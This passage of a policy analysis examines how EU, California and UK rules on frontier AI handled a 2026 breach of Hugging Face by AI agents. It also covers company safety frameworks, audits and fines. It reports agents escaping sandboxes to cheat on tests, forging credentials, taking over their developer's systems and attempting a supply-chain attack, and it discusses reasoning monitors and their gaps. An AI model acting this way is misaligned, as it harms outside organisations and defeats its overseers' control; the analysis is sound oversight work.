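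Another part of the argument rests on duties that cover a model's whole lifecycle, such as notifying the Commission during training and assessing risks from the model's development. If Article 2(8) excluded everything before release, these duties would have little left to apply to.

This argument is strong for a model that a company plans to release to customers. It's weaker for the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because one can read the early duties as preparation for a release, and OpenAI didn't plan to release that model.

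The third part avoids the problem because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology firms, points out that this model is a released product, available in Europe, whose provider has duties under the Act. According to OpenAI, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the break-in methods and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers only testing before a model reaches the market. DW reported that GPT-5.6 launched in July, so the exact date matters. If Europeans could already use the model when its agents joined the attack, the exemption can hardly cover what those agents did.

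That is probably the best argument that this breach had to be reported, though it depends on a coincidence. If only the research model had taken part, the AI Office would have had to rely on the two weaker arguments. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) likewise concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The dispute also affects the Commission's power to test models. If the Act doesn't apply to a research model, OpenAI could argue that the AI Office has no right to examine the model that would best explain the breach.

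Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, in the Code or in guidance, how companies should report incidents during pre-release testing, and compares this with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones. Guidance would be quick, and companies that have signed the Code would probably follow it. But guidance can't create a duty that the Act excludes. If a court adopted the broad reading of Article 2(8), only an amendment could create that duty, and lawmakers were already discussing one in September.

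### What the Commission asked

The Commission could not enforce any of this in July, but it moved fairly quickly once its powers took effect in August. The unit using those powers had 36 people at the time, according to The Next Web.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Not all developers of the most advanced models received one, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how the companies prevent people or AI models from stealing a model's weights, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about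 Article 55, Mätzler reports. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. These may have been among the August requests, since Virkkunen described similar topics in two October speeches, though she didn't name any company. One question was whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. The Commission evidently believes it has some authority before release, or at least was unwilling to wait until the legal question was settled.

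In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Office's question about how many incidents occurred matters most for judging the reporting system. If the office had received a report of every relevant incident, it wouldn't need to ask. By asking, it can find out about cases that the companies considered too minor to report, and a misleading answer to a formal request carries a fine. California and Britain can't legally compel a company to answer the same question.

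If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to reply. Fines for breaking the Act's rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

In late November the Commission was still gathering information. In an open letter, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to back the full sequence of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the EU must learn to verify what companies say, because the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. This is a fair criticism of the inquiry so far, because the AI Office has asked two companies to describe their own failures, and they know far more about what happened than the officials who will read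 their answers.

### Why California received no report

Only one kind of critical safety incident under SB 53 doesn't require actual harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that the breach "arguably" did not qualify as this kind of incident. New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically, so the same analysis would apply there.

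The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. This was arguably true here, since ExploitGym tests hacking skill on set tasks and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena found this condition the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody, caused limited financial harm, and fell far short of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it.

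They wrote in July, when the public record didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's August account strengthens the case for deception. Agents used unauthorized channels and forged administrator credentials for one of the company's systems. The company called the incident a "warning shot" that showed the possibility of losing control of such models. A state official could have used those words to argue that the breach revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

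California took the other view, saying that the breach didn't meet SB 53's threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That reading is defensible, since better hacking alone may not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. But the result is odd for a law that its supporters defend as a way to gather evidence. Someone must work out whether the model was deceptive, and what that implies for catastrophic risk, before knowing whether a report is due. Arnold and Llerena object that a report should produce this information, so the duty to send one shouldn't depend on already having it.

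A report to Cal OES might not have added much anyway, because SB 53 asks for so little detail that a company less willing to talk than OpenAI could have sent a single paragraph. In its voluntary account, OpenAI gave a day-by-day timeline, admitted that staff had seen warnings in May, and described what it was changing. In July, Arnold and Llerena had listed questions that a useful report would answer, including how the company detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI answered both five weeks after its first disclosure, and it chose when and how to do so.

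SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and internal use may still apply. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to monitor tests like these and failed to, the attorney general could sue. The penalty would be for breaking that promise, regardless of any harm to Hugging Face.

Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener said Newsom should have chosen the earlier bill, SB 1047. The best-known parts of that bill probably would not have prevented this breach. It required safety tests, but the agents escaped during a test. It also required companies to be able to shut down their models, and OpenAI stopped the test runs once it understood what was happening. From 10 to 19 July, the company did not know what its agents were doing, and the ability to shut them down would not have changed that.

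### OpenAI's proposal for training and testing

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. OpenAI, which supported the law only after Newsom signed it, was the first major developer to ask for changes to it.

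The proposal covers conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach clearly fits, and Anthropic's three cases probably do. But the definition doesn't cover an agent that takes over its own developer's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in the same week, because no third party is involved. It would also leave out agents that reach the internet without permission but do nothing harmful there, as happened in late May. A report about the May events might have led someone to ask questions before the attack in July.

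Critics doubted OpenAI's motives. Nathan Calvin, who had followed the company's dealings with the bill, found its claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". He still welcomed OpenAI's request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to many policymakers, and it helps when a leading developer says so. His response seems right. A company that has just had an embarrassing breach may well prefer a narrow rule that it helped to write, but the rule would still bind competitors that have disclosed nothing.

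OpenAI published the request only days before California's legislative session ended, leaving little time to act on it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's December bill, AB 1, is broader and also covers internal use.

### What AISI could see, and what happened in its own tests

OpenAI had no duty under British law to report anything, and AISI had no rules to enforce. AISI had access to GPT-5.6 Sol that month, but its arrangements with developers center on models they plan to release. An internal research model could easily fall outside those arrangements, and AISI would then have access only if the company volunteered it.

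AISI had nevertheless seen much of the behavior behind the breach. In March it published a way to measure whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its tests of hacking ability. In the breach, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox in order to cheat. AISI's testing had therefore revealed relevant model behavior without any statute. Neither SB 53's incident reports nor an EU request about a company's procedures would have revealed the same behavior in advance.

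Knowing that models tend to cheat didn't protect Hugging Face. AISI also tests the systems that developers use to monitor their models internally. OpenAI had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on the tests that led to the breach. An outside expert could have found these monitors effective, and the agents would still have gone unmonitored. Testers need to know where a company uses its safeguards, which requires access to the company as well as to the model.

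AISI then had an incident of its own during a routine hacking test with internet access. It publicly reported that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". One of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on. AISI described changes to its security on 1 October and published an analysis of the model's behavior on 23 October. It also found that, in simulations, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

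The AISI incident strengthens the evidence about the models' own behaviour. An agent again attacked outsiders, this time in a separate test run by a specialist government institute, which makes it harder to blame one company's carelessness. After July, one could still have blamed OpenAI's sandbox or Anthropic's misunderstanding with its partner. However, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so the incident doesn't show how easily they escape from isolation.

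It also exposes a risk of government testing that the British founding papers didn't discuss at length. Measuring the most a model can do requires running a powerful model with its safeguards off, the same combination that caused harm at the companies. Each additional tester adds another place where this can go wrong. The European Commission will face the same problem if it uses its power to test models with full access, and so will any evaluators that California places inside developers. Like OpenAI and Anthropic before it, AISI disclosed its failure, explained its repairs and decided for itself what to publish.

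### Incidents that nobody is looking for

In both the EU and California, the reporting deadlines sensibly begin only when the company learns of an incident. But Anthropic didn't find intrusions that may have dated back to April until it went looking in July. Even if every law had covered them, the reports would have arrived at about the same time as the public announcement.

A reporting duty on its own can give a company a reason not to look for incidents. A developer that never reviews its test records discovers nothing, so its reporting deadline never starts. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about risk assessments. If the law requires a company to report what its assessments find but sets no minimum for them, the company gains by doing fewer. The monitoring duty in OpenAI's proposal may therefore matter more than the wider scope. The Code's testing and security requirements also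 push European signatories to look for incidents, provided the requirements apply before release.

It is uncertain how much monitoring would help. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Küsters, writing before that report, thought that monitoring a model's reasoning offers little practical protection, because a warning sign that turns up across millions of test runs is very hard to act on. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors at the time of the breach, thoughKüsters took it as an example of monitors failing. Still, OpenAI tested its monitors on an attack it already understood, after using what it had learned to improve them. A new kind of attack will be harder to catch.

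The summer's incidents can't show how common such breaches are. People know about them because a victim noticed, a company searched its records, or outside researchers investigated, and a developer that didn't search would look safer than Anthropic does. The incidents also can't show whether European enforcement would have changed what OpenAI did in May, when someone on its staff first saw the agents on the internet, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone until August. OpenAI's notification to the AI Office is only weak evidence of how well the reporting duty works, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. A better test would be an incident that no victim has noticed and that a company discovers on its own, in a model it doesn't plan to release.

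## Whether the rules change what developers do

Most leading AI developers published a safety framework before any law required one, so a published framework is weak evidence that the law works. Showing that a rule changed a company's behavior requires some idea of what the company would have written, tested or held back without the rule.

### What companies already did before the Code

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the EU's Code with what companies were already doing. They took the safety section of the Code's third draft, which had 16 commitments, and searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure. For a measure on outside testing, a relevant passage might be a line in a system card that names the testers. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic,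 Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, at least five companies had published something relevant.

The drafters had therefore mostly written down things that some companies already did, or at least said they did. That weakens the complaint that the Code's requirements are impossible to meet. It also means the Code should get less credit when a signatory tests whether a model could help with biological weapons, since the company might well have run the same test anyway.

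The Code could still change a lot of what developers do. Five companies out of more than a dozen may be fewer than half, and a relevant passage can fall far short of what a measure requires. The study made no claim about legal compliance.

A rule can also matter without changing anything at first. A company that tests voluntarily can stop when a rival is about to release a better model, but under the Code it can't stop without breaking its commitments. This effect would only become visible when a company wanted to stop, so it is easy to miss in a survey of current practice.

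### What the frameworks promised at the end of 2025

A few months later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

The study's "peer ceiling" is the score of a hypothetical framework that combines the best existing practice on each criterion from the twelve companies. That score is 54%, three times the median. It is a more useful benchmark than aviation, which a young industry should not be expected to match.

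Some promises were missing almost everywhere:

- All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They used words like "severe" without saying how anyone would measure severity.
- Most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified yet.
- For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do, with few actual safeguards.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

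The Code asks for much of this. If it changes what companies promise, the change should appear in these areas first, because so few companies made such promises voluntarily.

The December 2025 scores are mostly a baseline for that comparison, because the EU's duties had applied for only four months, without enforcement, and SB 53 had not taken effect. The scores also cover only what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores what companies disclose about their models after release, likewise warns that a low score shows missing disclosure and doesn't prove misconduct.

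### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI defines its own risk levels. OpenAI was in effect saying that the model might help people cause significant cyber harm, especially if automated or used at scale.

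Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group said the framework required special safeguards for a model with this rating, meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

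OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The company had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

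This defense works only if the trigger for the safeguards includes autonomy as well as a high cyber rating, and if the substitute tests are good enough to rule autonomy out. The Midas Project disputed both points and noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

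The timing of the clarification is awkward for OpenAI even if its reading is correct. The company explained its rule only after it had tested the model and knew which reading would let it go ahead without the extra safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, which seems a reasonable minimum.

An ambiguous promise is also harder to enforce when the company wrote it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't require them to treat a safety framework that way. The attorney general would have to show what the framework meant, then perhaps argue with OpenAI's engineers about whether a model can work alone long enough to count as autonomous. OpenAI could also rewrite the sentence, provided it published a justification within 30 days. The rewrite wouldn't excuse an earlier violation,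 but it would settle the question in the company's favor for the next model.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The law allowed the group to allege a violation punishable by a fine, rather than only a broken promise. OpenAI publicly defended its interpretation. As far as outsiders can tell, the law did not change how OpenAI released the model.

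In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office has since been "beefing up" its AI expertise, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Its announced actions against OpenAI concern the summer's hacks. It opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

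The lawsuit resembles an SB 53 case in alleging that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how carefully it monitored and isolated its experiments. But the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, so the state might still argue that OpenAI broke SB 53. Even so, California could probably have brought most of this lawsuit without SB 53.

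### How companies rewrote their promises

If enforceable promises make companies cautious, their frameworks should have become weaker or vaguer after January 2026. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version that could be found of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, the strength of the obligation (for example, by replacing "must" with "may"), how much the company would disclose, or what happened as a result.

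Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies often left these changes out of their own accounts of a revision. Eight revisions came with such an account and contained 392 material changes, including new commitments. For 118 of them, the account didn't mention the change at all. For another 134, it named only the general area, as when a company reports that it has made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive without saying which ones. The share that a reader could not fully identify was therefore

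(118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64%

Companies were also less open about changes that loosened a commitment. Readers could not fully identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined a threshold for AI research partly by using the example of a doubling in the rate of progress. Its revision dropped the number and referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress, while the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels.

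The 75% figure is more reliable than the 64%. A language model did much of the first round of classification, and no second person classified the changes independently. When other models repeated part of the work, their classifications mostly agreed on whether a commitment had become weaker, but agreed less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part.

The revisions published since SB 53 took effect vary a great deal:

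| Framework revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Companies were already weakening their commitments before January 2026, so enforceability probably isn't the main reason. Before that date, 78% of the changes to existing commitments loosened them, compared with 72% afterwards. Companies may have been responding to competition, or correcting promises they had made before they understood what keeping them would involve.

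The later record looks better when new commitments are counted. From January 2026, companies strengthened or added 166 commitments and loosened 117, whereas in the earlier revisions they strengthened or added 84 and loosened 113. Meta alone accounts for 70 of the 166, which weakens the case for crediting the new laws. In the same period, the other companies loosened 106 commitments and strengthened or added 96. The count also gives every commitment equal weight, although a promise to stop training a dangerous model matters more than a promise to review a document each year.

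Anthropic's version 3.0 was the largest loosening. The company openly explained why it was relaxing promises it had made regardless of what its competitors did. In that explanation, it didn't mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document.

That document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, is probably the clearest sign that SB 53 has changed a company's conduct. Anthropic first published it in December 2025, weeks before the law took effect, and its promise to justify material changes within 30 days follows the statute almost word for word. Anthropic also promises to list the changes, which goes beyond the statute. But it has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers can't check the list against them.

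In May 2026, OpenAI published a compliance document called the Frontier Governance Framework. The company says it will assess each new model for the Code's four compulsory risks (cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a tier from one to three for each. Papadatos had found no framework in July 2025 that fully covered all four, so the Code very likely explains why OpenAI chose them.

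The new text had little visible effect on OpenAI's releases. In September, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 again (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It had rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not assess loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation of our approach" and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match specific regulations.

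If OpenAI assigned the tiers without publishing them, it followed its framework but may have left out something that SB 53 requires in a release report. If it never assigned them, it broke its promise. Either way, the law seems to have led OpenAI to write a document that it treats as a description for regulators, while its engineers work from a different one.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, a copy that marks every edit, would show readers what had changed, and Anthropic already publishes redlines for most of its revisions. This would take very little work. Companies could still weaken their frameworks, but critics would no longer need to trace hundreds of sentences to find out whether they had.

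### Pauses that no regulator ordered

OpenAI made larger changes to its conduct in August and September 2026 without a legal order. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

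*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes changes OpenAI has made. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

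It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that developers typically use. A company can argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, that the company's safeguards would contain the model if it tried, or that the model is unlikely to try. A company can no longer make the first argument for a model that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra, so it has to rely on its safeguards or the model's tendencies.

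The incidents best explain when OpenAI stopped training. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had responded to escaped agents by closing the gaps and restarting its tests. In September, it stopped all frontier training for eleven days over one research model's limited access. SB 53 and the EU's duties were in force on both occasions, so they alone can't explain why OpenAI stopped training only the second time.

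Several other things had changed by September, which makes the comparison less reliable. OpenAI's managers may have underestimated the earlier problem. Outside pressure had also grown. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. California's investigation and the European AI Office's first formal requests followed the same month.

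Most of this pressure came from the Hugging Face breach, so the incidents and the pressure are hardly rival explanations. The European powers are the exception, because they were due to begin on 2 August with or without the breach. They may have made OpenAI more cautious, but the August pause came six days before the first requests. The best guess is that the breach caused the pauses, while officials and critics made it harder to resume as if nothing had happened.

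Commercial motives probably played a part too. OpenAI asked California for a tougher law three days after announcing its first pause. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might reassure regulators and investors and also hinder competitors. A pause can reassure the same people, but a company in a close race gives up training time to do it, so eleven days without frontier training is better evidence of a change in conduct than a new policy document.

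Regulation may have had more influence on the safety cases, because the Code already requires a Model Report, which is close to a safety case. OpenAI had signed the Code a year before the breach, so its staff would have had to prepare such arguments for the AI Office anyway. The new policy applies safety cases to earlier stages, including internal use, where the law is least clear.

Voluntary changes are also easy to reverse. OpenAI can drop its safety cases next year unless it writes them into the framework that SB 53 makes binding, and even then it could rewrite the framework. Its pauses don't oblige any competitor to pause.

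### What an auditor could check

Outsiders can check a company's documents against each other, as the Midas Project and Zhu did, but rarely against what happened inside the company. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public had heard of only a few of these cases.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety claims using information that companies don't publish. This could include a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much confidence they justify.

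| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
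| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Whether the company is deceiving the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows why the difference between the two lower levels matters. An auditor at AAL-1 might repeat OpenAI's tests of autonomy and judge their quality. An auditor at AAL-2 might also read the Safety Advisory Group's records and interview its members. That could reveal whether OpenAI had always read its framework as requiring both conditions, or had settled on that reading shortly before the release. The AAL-2 auditor could also quickly find out whether anyone had assigned risk tiers to GPT-6 Astra.

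Access to the company might also have helped before the Hugging Face breach. An auditor who asked for a list of current experiments and their safeguards might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on the hacking tests, if the audit took place at the right time. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and the conclusions to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. They also propose extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

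The usual objection is that auditors give their customers what they want. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor may drop a firm that asks too many questions. The proposal would make auditors disclose their financial ties, stop companies from shopping around for a lenient firm, and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. It also calls for other ways of paying auditors but has not yet settled on one. Many of its contributors work for organizations that test AI models or certify products, so they have an interest in this market's growth, though they also know its problems well.

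Secrecy is a more practical difficulty, because a spy could steal a model's inner workings through any auditor with access to them. Auditors could view the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict agreements. Companies already accept similar arrangements with financial auditors and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. A small group of auditors with deep access would probably be safer than a large group with limited access, but the industry already has too few qualified auditors.

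When a company sets the standards it is audited against, the auditor needs the old versions of its framework as well as the current one. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current text will accept every unannounced change as part of the baseline. For example, a developer could drop a test without announcing it and still pass its audit a few months later.

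## What each government can do when a developer refuses to cooperate

An auditor can refuse to approve a company that withholds an old version of its framework, but can't force the company to provide it. Similarly, AISI can't force a developer to hand over an unreleased model. After the summer's incidents, this limit mattered less than it might have because OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to talk and voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Another developer might ignore a request for its test records, refuse access to outside testers and release its model on schedule.

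In the European Union, the Commission can fine a developer for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. Each is "finable on its own", the lawyer Elisabetta Righini says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, so the Commission doesn't have to prove first that the model is dangerous, which would be hard to do without the developer's records.

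SB 53 gives no California official a right to the records, but the attorney general can demand them in an investigation, as the September subpoena to OpenAI shows. A developer that turned away outside testers would violate SB 53 only if it had promised them access in its own framework. In Britain, refusing would not break any frontier AI rule.

### What the maximum penalties come to

The maximum European fine depends on the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, T:

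maximum fine = the higher of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with annual turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days of a company's average revenue.

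Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover, for companies that refuse information or access as for those that break the Act's other rules. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which appears to be a mistake.

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, but it doesn't specify how to count violations. A court that accepted the Midas Project's second complaint against OpenAI, about four missing risk tiers for each of three releases, might find one violation (a single failure to follow the framework), three (one for each release) or twelve (one for each missing tier).

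The table applies these counts to a company with Alphabet's turnover, treating a dollar as equal to a euro for simplicity.

| Regime | Maximum penalty | Share of one week's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €9 billion | 156% |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.02% |
| California, three violations | $3 million | 0.05% |
| California, twelve violations | $12 million | 0.2% |
| United Kingdom | None | None |

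A company of this size earns $1 million in less than two minutes. California would need to prove about 9,000 violations to match the maximum European fine. If a company skipped all fifty hacking exercises it had promised and a court counted each as a separate violation, the penalty would be less than 1% of a week's revenue.

The European fine is also less severe for a fast-growing company, because the maximum is based on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. If its revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.5 billion, the maximum fine in December 2026 would be $135 million, which the company took in about every day and a half in early 2026. If the Commission waited until January, the maximum would be based on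 2026 revenue and would rise to at least $489 million, even if Anthropic had taken in nothing after June.

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is seeking an injunction as well as money. An order to isolate test environments properly could constrain OpenAI's conduct more than any penalty in the table, and the company couldn't just pay and carry on as before.

### How likely a company is to pay

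A company deciding whether to cooperate will discount these maximums by the chance of paying them. Suppose that Alphabet's managers see a one in ten chance of a European fine, and expect it to be a tenth of the maximum. The expected cost is

0.1 × 0.1 × €9 billion = €90 million

This is less than three hours' revenue. In California, the same one in ten chance of paying for twelve violations gives an expected cost of $1.2 million. The company could lose much more than either sum by delaying a major model for three weeks of extra testing. The probabilities are invented, but even the maximum European fine would do little to deter companies that don't expect the Commission to impose it.

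The best precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. At that pace, the first fine for a frontier developer would come no earlier than August 2027. But he also argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission demanding information and publishing preliminary findings, so an investigation can have an effect before it ends.

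The team enforcing that law was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience with competition cases. The AI Office unit that supervises the most capable models had 36 people when enforcement began. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, more than four times as many, though the two figures may not count quite the same jobs. The report also found the office's projected budget inadequate.

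Demanding documents takes few staff. The staff shortage matters more when officials must judge whether a company's hacking tests were good enough, or run their own. Outside experts could help, but they are scarce.

Much less is publicly known about the capacity of Cal OES or the attorney general's office, except that the latter recently hired AI specialists. California nonetheless sued OpenAI less than four months after the company admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, while the AI Office was still asking questions in late November. California has the weaker AI law but acted faster, mostly because it already had general laws and lawyers experienced in enforcing them.

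The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the EU's competition rules for digital markets, President Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. The fine shows that the Commission is willing to punish a large American company. But tariffs would hurt European exporters that have nothing to do with AI, and their governments would probably urge the Commission to be lenient next time.

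### Keeping a model out of Europe

The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model may worry a developer more than a fine. Suppose that a company earns 20% of its revenue in the EU, all of it from one model. If the Commission took the model off the market, the company would lose more than the maximum fine after 55 days:

(0.03 / 0.20) × 365 ≈ 55

A company with several models would lose less, because customers could switch to another of its products. But customers who moved to a competitor might not come back when the order ended.

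The company can also act first by withholding a new model from Europe. On the figures above, leaving the EU would cost it almost seven times the maximum fine every year, so a threat to leave is hard to believe. A threat to launch a month late is much more credible, because the company would lose only a month of European sales of that model. Developers can use such delays to press for lighter rules without disobeying the current ones.

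The EU may also be unable to test a model that its developer doesn't offer in Europe. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, for months before the company agreed to share it in June 2026. The Commission couldn't compel access until August. Even now, a developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it has never offered in the EU. Europeans would still face some of the danger, because criminals elsewhere could use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon, and the hospital's security staff couldn't use it to find the flaws first.

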